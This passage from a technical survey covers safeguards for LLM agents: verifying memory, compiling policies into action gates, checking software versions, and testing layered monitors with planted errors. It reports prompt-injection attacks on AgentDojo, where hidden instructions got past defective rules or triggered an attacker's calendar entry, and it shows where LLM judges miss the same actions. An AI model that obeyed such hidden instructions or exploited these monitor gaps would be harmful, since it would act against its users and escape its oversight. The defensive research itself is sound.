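- A consistency check from the system A-MemGuard rejected between 0% and 18% of the false claims, because the sources they cited did support them.
- Mem0, a widely used memory system, merges duplicates. It mostly folded new false claims into false beliefs that it already held, so the store became tidier but no more accurate.
- Policies that required two independent sources admitted at most 13% of the true claims, and rewording a copy was often enough to make it look independent.
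- A rule that admitted only claims from authoritative types of source refused 84% to 88% of the false claims. When the researchers labelled a reworded falsehood as an official register, however, the answering model repeated it in 70% of cases.

The falsehoods in this benchmark came from the sources, and the agents mostly copied them correctly. An extraction error would probably get past the last rule more often than these falsehoods did, since a lock file is an authoritative source for the version that the extractor misread. It would get past a check like A-MemGuard's less often, provided the check reads the file itself.

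### Withdrawing what rests on a false claim

Correcting the claim "Billing uses Larch 2.4.2" should also remove the two claims that followed from it. Jon Doyle described a method for this in 1979, called the truth maintenance system. The system stores each belief with its justifications. Each justification is a set of other beliefs that together are enough to support the belief. The system keeps a derived belief as long as it still holds every belief in at least one of its justifications. When a belief is withdrawn, the system checks the beliefs that depended on it, withdraws any that have no complete justification left, and repeats the process for the beliefs that depended on those.

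In the example, "Billing is not affected" has one justification, which consists of the wrong version number and the advisory. Retracting the version number therefore also retracts this claim, and then the claim about the payments server. If an engineer had separately confirmed that Billing never calls the vulnerable code, "Billing is not affected" would have a second justification and would rightly remain in memory.

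Doyle's method works when a program draws the inferences, because the program can log exactly which beliefs it used. The dependency map in Grounded Continuation follows the same principle, but a language model reports the links. Two studies from 2026 measure how reliable such reports are.

### When the model misses a dependency

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, studied agents that publish software and other objects after verifying them. In one simulated history, a library passes verification while using an AI model signed with a certain key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked, and six sessions after that asks the agent to publish the library. The agent's memory contains a record that the library passed, which was true at the time, but the record doesn't include the key.

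The Tether system adds one field to each stored verdict, listing the exact versions the verdict depends on. The model that writes the memory fills in this field after each session. Before the agent reads a passing verdict, ordinary code follows the links through the whole store. If anything the verdict depends on, directly or indirectly, has failed or has a newer version, the code marks the verdict as unsettled, and the agent has to verify the object again.

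The researchers tested this on 720 requests in 60 simulated histories, with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna in every role. The table covers objects that no longer passed because something they depended on had failed. The last column instead covers all objects and gives the number of verification calls per object.

| Memory | Failing objects published | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent verifies everything | 0% | 1.00 |
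| Separate claims without links | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem, which links related notes | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Separate claims, all verdicts withdrawn after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Leaving the agent to work out the connection was a poor substitute. When the claims were separate, the agent often relied on a stale verdict without checking. It published 645 of 657 such objects when it had retrieved nothing about the failure, and 199 of 318 even when it had a record about the failure in its context.

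Tether's results depend on whether the model records the links. In the main test, users stated each dependency in the same message that asked for the verification, and the model recorded 99.8% of the links. In a smaller test, users sometimes stated the dependencies in a different session. When that session came before the verification, the model recorded 84.0% of the links and the agent published 9.4% of the failing objects. When it came afterwards, the model recorded 65.8% of the links and the agent published 22.1% of the failing objects. Across this test, the agent published 1 of 370 failing objects whose links were complete and 40 of 81 that lacked a link. With a weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the agent published 30.1% of the failing objects even in the main test, partly because the model failed to record links and partly because it failed to record the failures.

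A wrong version number in a link can do the same damage as a missing link. Suppose Billing's verdict rests on Larch 2.4.1, but the model records 2.4.2. When an advisory reports that 2.4.1 is vulnerable, the code follows the link to 2.4.2, which is still in good standing, and leaves the old verdict in place. Tether also has to start from a known failure, so if nobody notices that the extractor misread the lock file, it withdraws nothing. Wang and colleagues advise that when links may be incomplete, an agent that must avoid even one bad publication should keep verifying everything.

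### When the model gives the wrong reasons

An error in a recorded reason can also keep a claim in memory when it should be removed. In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) had Claude Sonnet build a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, from 300 cancer research abstracts, 61 of them from retracted papers. The model extracted claims, merged names that meant the same thing and summarized related facts. For each merge and summary, it had to write a "receipt", a list of alternative sets of evidence, each supposedly enough on its own to support the result.

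If L(a) is the receipt for item a, and D is the evidence that somebody has withdrawn, then a survives when:

some set S in L(a) has no member in D

Code can apply this rule to the whole graph of 24,381 items in at most 21 milliseconds. To check whether the receipts were right, Choudhary removed the withdrawn evidence, showed the model what was left, and asked it five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. An item counted as alive if at least four of the five answers were yes and as dead if at most one was.

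The table shows how often the receipts agreed with this test, first after withdrawing the retracted papers and then after withdrawing every claim that used an unsound type of relation.

| Item | Receipt | Retracted papers | Unsound relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged names | One per merge | 68.4% | 84.6% |
| Summaries | One list for the whole summary | 33.3% | 36.4% |
| Sentences in summaries | One per sentence | 100% | 87.6% |

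Every error in the second row was a summary kept when it should have been removed. The two withdrawals affected only 7 and 25 summaries, but ten more random withdrawals produced errors in the same direction, with 41% of 109 summaries wrongly kept. The errors came mostly from the format of the receipts. For example, a summary might read "Billing uses Larch 2.4.2. The payments server blocks remote logins," with separate evidence for each sentence. If the receipt lists the two sets of evidence as alternatives, the evidence about the server keeps the whole summary in memory even after the version number has lost its support. Asking for one receipt per sentence removed most of these errors, although the model then wrote shorter sentences, averaging 7 words instead of 16.

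Even imperfect records of the reasons behind each item were much better than none. Choudhary ran 300 searches after the retractions and counted how many returned an item that should have been deleted among the top ten results. Deleting only the directly extracted claims, as current systems do, left 28.0% of searches with such an item. Using all the recorded reasons to decide what else to delete reduced this to 0.8%, and also deleting every summary that had lost any evidence reduced it to 0.4%. Most of the graph consisted of links that code had derived by fixed rules, and the recorded reasons for those links are exact.

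Rebuilding the graph without the retracted papers would not have been cleaner, because two builds from identical papers differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248. The test of the receipts can also miss errors. It checks whether the model would still reach a conclusion, and a model may do so from what it learned in training, so a wrong version number could pass if it happens to be a familiar one.

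### When to check

A safeguard can check a claim against its source when the agent stores it, examine the claim's recorded reasons when the agent retrieves it, or go back to the source just before the agent acts.

| Time of check | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| At storage | At least one model call for every claim, used or not | Anything that changes later, and false sources |
| At retrieval | Recording the links, then new checks on withdrawn claims | Missing or wrong links, and errors that nobody has reported |
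| Before use | A fresh look at the source for every claim behind an action | Claims that influenced earlier steps, and sources that no longer exist |

Whether an agent needs fewer checks by checking claims when it stores them or before each use depends on how often it uses them. If it stores 1,000 claims and uses 100 of them three times each, checking at storage takes 1,000 checks and checking before each use takes 300. If it uses all 1,000 claims three times each, checking before each use takes 3,000.

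*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares an early and a late check on cases in which a later event indirectly undermines something an agent remembers, such as a new destination that makes a saved train booking useless. Its own system, the late check, examines the memory when an agent returns to work that others have changed. It scored 58.9% and used about 500,000 tokens per case. CUPMem, the early check, revises stored information as changes arrive. It was more accurate, at 80.6%, but used about 2 million tokens per case, four times as many. Simpler methods scored 30% to 33% with about 217,000 tokens. Neither result covers extraction errors, and TRACE's provenance check requires a record of the source but doesn't test whether the source is true.

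GitHub (2026) chose to have its coding assistant, Copilot, check memories before using them. Copilot stores each memory with references to the lines of code that support it, and checks the memory against those lines when it needs it. GitHub considered a separate service that would clean up stored memories in the background, but expected it to be complex and its model calls to be expensive. Memories also expire after 28 days, according to GitHub's (2026) announcement of the feature. This kind of check would catch the misread version number, but it would catch the claim "The payments server no longer needs the block" only if that memory could also be traced back to the lock file.

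A check before use can prevent harm but leave the false belief in place. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) gave agents in a simulated mining settlement a false report from a source they trusted. A ledger compared every attempted action with the real state of the settlement and refused all 5,455 attempts based on the report. But the agents could not learn from a refusal, so each run wasted about 900 actions. When a claim fails a check before use, the safeguard should therefore also withdraw the stored claim, follow its links to the claims derived from it, and mark those as unsettled until somebody has compared them with their sources.

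## Gating actions on extracted rules and software versions

A gate applies a rule to facts, and a language model may have extracted either of them. In the deployment case, the gate had the right rule but the wrong software version. The error can also be in the rule instead.

### Compiling a written policy into rules

Companies mostly write their policies for people, so the policies have to be translated before code can enforce them. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that uses an LLM to do this. Each rule it produces contains a condition, a list of the tools it guards and the policy sentence it came from. A rule can be a prohibition, which blocks a tool call while its condition is true, or a precondition, which blocks the call until its condition is true.

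The compiler works in four steps:

1. Code splits the policy into clauses.
2. An LLM proposes rules for each clause, choosing the conditions from a fixed list that a person has prepared. It does this five times, and a later vote keeps only the rules that most of the runs produced.
3. Code checks whether each proposed rule can work, and repairs or rejects it if not.
4. Code writes out the surviving rules, with a log of every repair and rejection.

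For example, an airline's policy includes the rule "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". The LLM turns this into a rule that prohibits using the tool for changing flights when the booking is in basic economy. When an agent tries to use that tool, the gate checks the booking data and allows or blocks the call within microseconds, without an LLM. The gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't satisfy a condition by claiming it's true.

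Yu and colleagues tested the rules on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, with an agent based on a 26-billion-parameter model. With the gate, the share of the agent's attempted data changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for airline data and from 30.8% to 6.9% for retail data, as measured by a separate set of hand-written rules. The airline improvement looks smaller if a single "yes" from the user may cover several announced changes, because the rate without the gate is then 36.8%.

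### Rules that cannot work

Many of the LLM's proposed rules would have failed in use. The table shows the defects found in the third step. The counts include repeats because the LLM processed each policy five times.

| Defect | Example | Airline (79 proposals) | Retail (53 proposals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | Customers must identify themselves first, but the rule blocks the tools that identify them | 0 | 4 |
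| The rule demands approval for harmless lookups | The user must confirm before the agent checks a flight's status | 5 | 0 |
| The condition needs an input that the tool doesn't have | A condition about insurance guards the tool for changing flights | 8 | 1 |
| Nothing can ever satisfy the condition | Customers must identify themselves, but the airline has no tool for that | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool, and code can't narrow it | A rule about compensation covers all tools | 11 | 2 |
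| Total | | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

None of the proposals named a tool that didn't exist, so a check of the names alone would have accepted them all.

To measure what the checks prevent, Yu and colleagues compiled the same set of proposals with and without them. With the checks, the compiler produced eight airline rules and four retail rules, all of which could work. Without them, it produced 14 airline rules, eight of which could not work, and five retail rules, three of which could not work. One of the faulty retail rules would have made every conversation fail by preventing the agent from identifying the customer. A stronger, frontier model also wrote a faulty rule, which would have blocked every airline call, but a check removed it when the gate loaded the rules.

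Most of these defects cause false blocks, which users soon notice. But the same defect can cause a false pass if the gate treats missing information differently. Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the texts that an agent reads. In that version, a prohibition has no effect if its condition needs an input that the tool lacks. On tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, 15 of 105 attacks succeeded, all by getting past a rule with this defect. Repairing the rule stopped all 15, but the repaired rule refused any target that the user hadn't named, and the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

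A rule can also run correctly but misstate the policy. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are appropriate. The rule passed every check in the third step. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying recorded conversations, in which the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs.

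The basic-economy rule has a subtler fault. It also blocks cabin upgrades, which another clause allows for these customers, because upgrades go through the same tool. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. The researchers found it only by having another LLM review the refusals and then checking the disputed ones against the transcripts.

### Why a missing rule is a false pass

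When a rule is missing, the gate allows every action that only that rule would have stopped. Each of these is a false pass, and the gate logs no violation. A wrong rule at least leaves a record that somebody can inspect.

Missing rules may also be more common than wrong ones. AgentSpec is a system that enforces rules while an agent runs, and an LLM wrote its rules for embodied agents such as robots. Yu and colleagues cite a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96% for those rules. At those rates, if a policy needed 100 rules, an LLM would write about 71 of them, miss about 29, and add about three wrong ones.

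The 40 violations that remained in the NOMOS retail test show the same pattern. Of these, 26 broke clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. The other 14 broke the clause requiring the customer's confirmation, mostly because the compiled rule did not guard the tool for changing an address.

The tool that measures violations can have the same gap. The hand-written retail rules at first did not properly cover two clauses, one about where refunds may go and one about exchanging an item for itself. After an audit found this, adding two rules raised the measured violation rate with the gate from 3.3% to 6.9%, even though the gate had not changed.

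As a precaution, a designer can list every clause in the policy and require each to have either a rule or a person's note explaining why it needs none. NOMOS stores the source sentence with every rule, so code could list the uncovered clauses. The designer can also block any tool that changes data unless a rule covers it, but this helps only with tools that have no rules at all. The retail tool for exchanging items had four rules, and none stopped the agent from exchanging an item for itself.

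Version rules can have the same problem. If an extractor drops an advisory's separate warning about version 3.0.0, the resulting rule allows that version.

### Testing what an action assumes

Facts can also come from the proposed action itself. A command that runs the file `reproduce.py` assumes that the file exists. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, present a tool that finds such assumptions in a coding agent's actions and tests them first:

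1. It converts the action to a standard form and adds the source code of any Python script that the action would run.
2. It parses the code into a syntax tree, which represents the structure of the program, and lists what the code needs, such as a file, a module or a command.
3. It tests each item on the live system without changing anything.
4. If a test shows that an assumption is false, it reports the mismatch.

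In one example, an agent's script contained the line `from dvc import DVC`, which works only if a package called `dvc` is available and defines something called `DVC`. StateMirror found the package but no such definition, so it flagged the action.

Because StateMirror uses no language model, it can't misread a value as an LLM can, but it can still overlook an assumption. Shan and colleagues tested it on 2,508 actions, of which 1,401 contained a false assumption. It caught 1,011 of these and raised 64 false alarms, for a precision of 0.940, a recall of 0.722 and an F1 score of 0.817. The best of three LLM judges had an F1 score of 0.604 and took a median of 18 seconds per action, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for StateMirror. Of StateMirror's 390 misses, 288 arose while it was working out the assumptions, before it tested them.

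These results are weak evidence about wrong versions. In an earlier sample of 4,398 agent runs, Shan and colleagues confirmed 9,595 actions with false assumptions and labelled only four of them as version mismatches. But they found their cases by searching for failed commands and error messages, so the count would exclude a wrong version that installs and runs normally. They built the test set in a similar way. It contained only 13 errors about the runtime environment, the category closest to version errors, and StateMirror missed 12 of them.

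### Passing or holding uncertain cases

When StateMirror can't determine whether an assumption is true, it lets the action pass. This suits a tool meant to save time, because if it doesn't detect that a file is missing, the command fails a moment later and the agent tries something else. In a test on 79 tasks, blocking faulty actions cut the agent's running time by 15.8%, but the agent solved 48 tasks either way. A security gate can't rely on a later failure to reveal its mistakes, because a program with a vulnerable library can run for months without an error.

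*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) calls the first outcome a clean failure and the second a silent failure. The form of an action can determine which one occurs. Suppose an agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file that has gained a line at the top since the agent read it. The edit overwrites the wrong lines and appears to succeed. In Althoubi's tests, a shift of one line made 99.1% of such edits corrupt the file silently. Edits that quoted the exact code to be replaced never corrupted it silently, because they fail when the quoted code is missing. A deployment command can have similar protection if it names the version it expects and stops when it finds a different one.

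Althoubi also tested a way to combine certain and uncertain checks on shell commands. Two exact checks test whether the shell can parse the command and whether the program exists. They caught half of the invalid commands and flagged no valid ones, so a gate can safely block commands that fail them. A third check compares the command's options with the program's help text. Adding it raised the detection rate to 95.8%, but it also flagged 10.0% of valid commands because help texts are often incomplete. Althoubi therefore suggests using it only to warn the agent.

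Ignoring one ambiguous type of option reduced false alarms to 7.0%. The detection rate did not fall, but only because the benchmark contained no invalid options of that type. In real use, ignoring that type would presumably let some errors through.

A warning is enough when a mistake would make the action fail cleanly and do no harm. When a mistake would go unnoticed, the gate should hold an uncertain action unless the expected loss from waiting is greater than from going ahead.

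A rule's wording determines what happens when a fact is missing. If the version field is empty, the rule "block if the installed version is below 2.4.2" allows the deployment, because nothing shows that the version is too low, while the rule "block until the installed version is known to be 2.4.2 or later" blocks it. For this reason, NOMOS prefers preconditions, like the second rule, for clauses about confirmation and authorisation. Neither rule guards against an incorrect version in the field.

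### Versions that language models choose

An agent that writes software often chooses the library versions itself, based on what its model learned in training. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* measures how safe those choices are. The researchers gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and asked them to note a version beside each library they used. Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of the answers included at least one version with a known vulnerability. Between 63% and 75% of the vulnerable versions had a flaw rated high or critical. Most of the flaws were already public when the models' training data ended.

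These rates probably overstate the problem, because the study included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability and assumed the latest release whenever a model gave no version. The vulnerable version it counted most often, Django 6.0.1, probably came from that assumption, because it was released after most of the models' training data ended.

Many of the chosen versions also didn't work. Only 19.7% to 63.2% of the answers passed a check that the versions could be installed together and matched the code. On a second set of 724 tasks, which came with tests to run, nine of the ten models passed fewer than 20%, mainly because the versions would not install.

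Incompatible versions usually cause a visible error, but vulnerable ones don't. For example, version 41.0.3 of the Python library `cryptography` has seven known vulnerabilities but installs without an error. StateMirror's search for visible failures would have missed this version.

The researchers compared two remedies. One was an instruction to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities. The other was version data, which code supplied by looking up a safe version of each library and adding it to the prompt. The table shows five of the ten models. The figures for vulnerable answers come from the Stack Overflow questions, and those for compatible answers come from the second set of tasks.

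| Model | Vulnerable, no remedy | Vulnerable, instruction | Vulnerable, version data | Compatible, no remedy | Compatible, instruction | Compatible, version data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% | 16.2% | 38.0% | 90.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.7% | 54.9% | 22.3% | 32.6% | 60.2% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 36.7% | 36.8% | 23.0% | 41.6% | 43.4% | 86.8% |
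| Llama-4-Scout | 51.7% | 49.9% | 27.6% | 23.3% | 21.0% | 78.6% |

The instruction made some models choose more compatible versions, but it hardly changed how often they chose vulnerable ones. Adding version data to the prompt improved both. Some risk remained, partly because every release of about 9% of the libraries had a known vulnerability. The models also added libraries that had no version in the prompt. A safeguard should therefore give the agent version data and still check the versions the agent uses.

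### Which versions are vulnerable

To check a version, the gate needs a list of vulnerable versions, and that information often starts as prose. *Towards the Detection of Inconsistencies in Public Security Vulnerability Reports* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2019) describes VIEM, an early system that extracts it in stages. One model marks the names and versions of vulnerable software, and a second matches the versions to the names.

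Both steps are difficult. One report lists 2.3.x as vulnerable and 3.0.0 and later as safe, so the first model has to leave out the safe versions. Another sentence mentions versions 5.7 and 5.8 of Microsoft's VBScript and versions 9 to 11 of Internet Explorer. That gives four possible pairs of a name and a version range, and the second model has to find the two correct ones. It can't rely on choosing the nearest name, because some reports put a name far from its versions.

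VIEM had a precision of 0.941 and a recall of 0.993 on reports that Dong and colleagues had labelled by hand. They then ran it on about 70,000 reports and summaries and compared the results with the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US government maintains. Only 59.82% listed exactly the same versions as the NVD. The NVD listed extra versions about as often as it left some out. Some of the mismatches may be VIEM's errors, but the researchers tested a small set of vulnerabilities by hand and confirmed mistakes in both the official entries and outside reports.

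A gate that relies on a vulnerability database will wrongly pass software if the database omits an affected version, and wrongly block it if the database lists an unaffected one. *Cleaning the NVD* (2020) cites an older study in which about 25% of the National Vulnerability Database's entries for Google Chrome had the wrong version.

Later work has not made the extraction reliable enough for a gate to use unchecked. *Aligning Core Aspects* (2025) extracts eight kinds of information, including software versions, from reports that show how to exploit a flaw, with an overall precision of 0.88 and recall of 0.81. These figures aren't directly comparable with VIEM's, because the reports and the extracted information differ. *VulCPE* (2025) criticises earlier extractors, including VIEM, for not fully capturing which vendor, product and version belong together, although VIEM's second model was designed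 to pair names with versions.

Designers can avoid much of this extraction by using databases that publish affected versions in structured form. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* uses one called OSV. Some OSV records list every affected version, while others give only the version that introduced the flaw and the one that fixed it. Code can expand such a range into a complete list using the package's release history. If the structured record and the advisory disagree, the gate should hold the action, because more accurate extraction wouldn't show which source is right.

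### Reading the version by program

A gate should not need a language model to find out which version is installed. A designer can use this procedure instead:

1. Find the environment in which the program will run, such as a particular server or container image, and the lock file that belongs to it. A developer's laptop may have different versions.
2. Use ordinary code to read the version from both the lock file and the installed package.
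3. Look up the package under its registered name. Python code imports the package `pillow` under the name `PIL`, so a search for "PIL" in a vulnerability database could find nothing and make the package look safe.
4. Check that the version exists. Models often write version 4.8.0 of `opencv-python`, but the real releases have a fourth number, as in 4.8.0.74.
5. Compare the version with the list of affected versions, using the ordering rules of that package system.
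6. Allow the deployment if both readings agree and the version is safe, and block it if both agree and the version is vulnerable. In all other cases, including a missing version, hold it.

In the deployment case, both readings would give 2.4.1, and the gate would block the vulnerable program. If the lock file listed 2.4.2 and the installed package listed 2.4.1, the gate would hold the deployment until somebody found out why they differed.

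The fifth step needs care because version numbers are not ordinary text or decimals. The table shows what happens if code compares them character by character, as in alphabetical sorting.

| Installed version | Vulnerable versions | Compared as text | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4.10 | Below 2.4.2 | Vulnerable (false block) | Safe |
| 2.4.9 | Below 2.4.10 | Safe (false pass) | Vulnerable |
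| 2.4.2rc1 | Below 2.4.2 | Safe (false pass) | Vulnerable |

The last row shows a release candidate, a test version that comes out before the final one and may lack the fix. Python's ordering rules place 2.4.2rc1 before 2.4.2, but its syntax for package requirements excludes 2.4.2rc1 from "<2.4.2". The gate's code should therefore compare the two versions directly.

Whether a package version works also depends on the environment. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* reports that when DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the versions, 90.8% of its answers were compatible with Python 3.10 but only 34.2% with Python 3.12. A check run in the wrong environment can therefore give the wrong result even if it reads every version correctly.

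### Libraries hidden inside packages

Even a correct reading of a lock file can miss a vulnerable library, because some Python packages contain copies of other libraries that the file doesn't list. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications*, give the example of `igraph`, which includes its own copy of libxml2. Only about 2% of the 100,000 packages they studied contain such copies, but 28% are affected, mostly because they depend on a package that does.

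The version number of a copied library can also mislead. Makers of operating systems often repair an old version instead of adopting a new one. Debian 9, for instance, kept version 1.1.0l of the encryption library OpenSSL but added fixes for 25 vulnerabilities. A gate that compared only "1.1.0l" with the advisories would treat all 25 as unfixed and cause false blocks.

Alexopoulos and colleagues built a tool that identifies the exact origin of a copied library. It computes a fingerprint of the library's code and looks for a match in a database of operating-system packages. If it finds none, it treats the library as built from the original source and usually gets the version by calling a library function that reports it. The tool correctly identified 216 of 217 test files. It then reported no false vulnerabilities and found 99.5% of the real ones. With four existing tools, at least two-thirds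 of the reported vulnerabilities were false.

The tool found the origin in 94.9% of cases where the library had a known vulnerability. The rest need other evidence, but five of the 50 most commonly copied libraries contain no version information. If a library has neither version information nor a fingerprint match, the gate should hold the deployment or send a query to the package's maintainers.

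### Facts that no program can read

Some facts are not in any file or database. Code can't look up which of two customers a user has in mind, or whether a manager who wrote "fine" was approving this deployment. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose a standard for such cases. An agent may act only if every claim that the action depends on meets at least one of these conditions:

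- The agent has seen evidence that the claim is true.
- The agent has asked the user about the claim, and the user has settled it or approved the action anyway.
- The agent has told the user about the doubt while the action is still reversible.

In practice, the agent should look up whatever it can without changing anything, and ask about the rest.

Whether an agent asks before acting depends heavily on what its tools return. In one test, a user asked the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation. The table shows how often 36 older agents acted without asking, averaged over 16 tasks of this kind.

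| Matching records | What the search returned | Agents acted |
|---|---|---|
| One | That record | 80% |
| Two | Both records | 20% |
| Two | One record and a total of two | 54% |
| Two | One record only | 79% |

Three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, never acted when the search listed two records or reported that there were two. When it returned one record with no sign of another, they acted in at least 93% of runs. The designer has to change the search, because better reasoning can't help an agent that has seen nothing to distinguish two matching records from one. A version check has the same problem if it reports only the first of two copies of Larch in a program, because the second may be the vulnerable one.

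Zhao and colleagues tested such a change on a retail benchmark after adding a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the search returned the wrong customer first, older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of the conversations. The researchers then changed the search to require the customer's street and return an account only if the street matched. With this change, the agents completed almost as many tasks as they did without the second customer.

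Users also make claims that the agent can check. In another group of tasks, users asked for actions such as deleting a folder, and the record showed that the folder still contained one item. Agents acted in 67% of runs when the user said nothing about the contents, but in only 28% when the user wrongly said the folder was empty. The false statement seems to have prompted them to compare it with the record. But saying "there is only one" reservation when there were two raised the rate from 65% to 78%. A gate should therefore require the lookup rather than rely on the agent to notice a contradiction.

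Designers sometimes replace a fact that code can't read with a simpler one that it can, and this creates errors. In one NOMOS test, a rule was supposed to allow a calendar entry only if the user had asked for it, but the code checked only whether the user had asked for some change. The user had asked the agent to send an email, so the gate also allowed a calendar entry that an attacker had requested in a hidden instruction.

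Asking the user about the exact action and using the answer only once is safer. The confirmation rule in NOMOS works roughly this way. Each "yes" covers one change, and the agent must ask again before retrying a failed change. An engineer's approval to deploy Billing with Larch 2.4.2 should likewise lapse if the version changes before the deployment runs.

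## Testing a whole safeguard with planted extraction errors

In a planted-error test, the tester replaces a correct claim with a wrong one and records how the rest of the safeguard responds. This is the reverse of oracle substitution, which replaces a wrong claim with the right one. Errors about which versions are vulnerable are rare in a random sample, but a tester can plant hundreds of them.

### Changing one field at a time

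The test has six steps:

1. Collect cases with reference claims, such as those from the extractor's audit. Include dangerous cases, which the gate should stop, and harmless ones, which it should allow.
2. Run each case with the correct claims and save the output of every layer, meaning each separate check. If the gate decides wrongly here, the fault isn't in the extraction, so repair it separately.
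3. Change one field of one claim. Keep the source text, rules, prompts and model versions the same.
4. Run the later layers again and save each output and the final action.
5. Compare the two runs and note which layer, if any, detected the error.
6. Restore the claim and repeat with another value or field. Also run some cases twice with no change, to measure how much the results vary by themselves.

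Hu's test of the "unverified" marker had a similar design, since the proposed action stayed the same while the wording about authorisation changed.

The table lists some errors to plant in the running example. Billing's lock file pins Larch 2.4.1, and the gate requires 2.4.2 or later. Payroll, another invented program, uses 2.4.2.

| Correct claim | Planted claim | Result if no layer detects it |
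|---|---|---|
| Billing uses 2.4.1 | Billing uses 2.4.2 | False pass |
| Billing uses 2.4.1 | Billing uses 9.7.3, which doesn't exist | False pass |
| Billing uses 2.4.1 | Billing uses 2.4.0 | Correct block, for the wrong reason |
| Billing uses 2.4.1 | No claim | Depends on how the rule treats missing facts |
| Payroll uses 2.4.2 | Payroll uses 2.4.1 | False block |
| Versions below 2.4.2 are vulnerable | Versions below 2.4.1 are vulnerable | False pass for Billing |

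The third row shows why the tester should record whether a layer detected the error as well as whether the action changed. The gate blocks 2.4.0 without detecting the error, and the same extractor might write 2.4.2 next time.

False passes and false blocks need separate rates because a combined rate hides the difference between them. Suppose that, after a planted error, a gate allows 6 of 300 dangerous cases and blocks 90 of 300 harmless ones. Its false-pass rate is 2% and its false-block rate is 30%, but its combined error rate is 16%.

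The unchanged runs also show which answers a safeguard would withhold without any planted errors, so it doesn't get credit for detecting errors when it withholds those answers. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that scores answers from a database and withholds doubtful ones. The system withheld about a third to two-fifths of the correct answers before the researchers planted any errors. The fair measure is how many of the remaining answers it withholds once they contain an error.

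Testers can plant several errors in one text if there are too many combinations to test separately. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used one clean copy of each scientific paper and three copies with about four errors each. Across the three copies, each of four kinds of error appeared once at each of three levels of severity. A gate's results are easier to interpret with one error per run.

The tester should also log what each layer could see and when. A layer that never receives the lock file can't detect a wrong version, so its failure is a fault in the design, not in the layer's judgement. Evidence can also arrive too late. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in the tool results of customer-service agents. In one example, a tool reported that it had changed a flight reservation when it hadn't. An agent could discover this by reading the reservation again, but some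 agents did so only after telling the customer that the change was complete. In 44 runs, an agent relied on a planted error and contrary evidence appeared at some point. The evidence came before the agent first used the affected fact in only 17 of those runs.

### How many tests are enough

If a safeguard lets through a share p of planted errors, the chance of seeing no false passes in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 tests, this chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so a tester who sees no false passes can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 1%. When there are no false passes, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing that p is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. One false pass in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

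The tests have to be independent. Planting 30 wrong versions in each of ten lock files gives 300 runs, but if a layer mishandles one unusual file, all 30 of that file's runs can be affected. The limit also applies only to the mix of errors tested. If the 300 tests cover six kinds of error equally, each kind has only 50 tests, and the limit for each is about 6%.

This limit is the share of planted errors that get through. To estimate the share of dangerous deployments, the tester multiplies the limit by how often the extractor makes such errors.

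### Whether two layers miss the same actions

Designers often add a second layer to a safeguard, hoping it will catch what the first one misses. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how well this works on 1,119 labelled agent actions, of which 560 should be blocked. One layer was a set of 174 rules that searched the text of an action for dangerous patterns. The others were four LLM judges (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models). Each layer could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review.

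The rules missed 13.4% of the actions that should be blocked, and Claude Opus missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1.4% of these actions (0.134 × 0.105). The measured rate was 1.3%, or 7 of 560. For other pairs, the measured rate was much higher than the prediction from multiplying their individual miss rates. The table counts a request for human review as a catch.

| Pair | Predicted share missed by both | Measured share missed by both |
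|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Rules and Claude Haiku | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Rules and Claude Sonnet | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet | 1.8% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku | 0.2% | 1.1% |

To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang calculates how many independent layers a pair is worth:

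n = ln P / ln g

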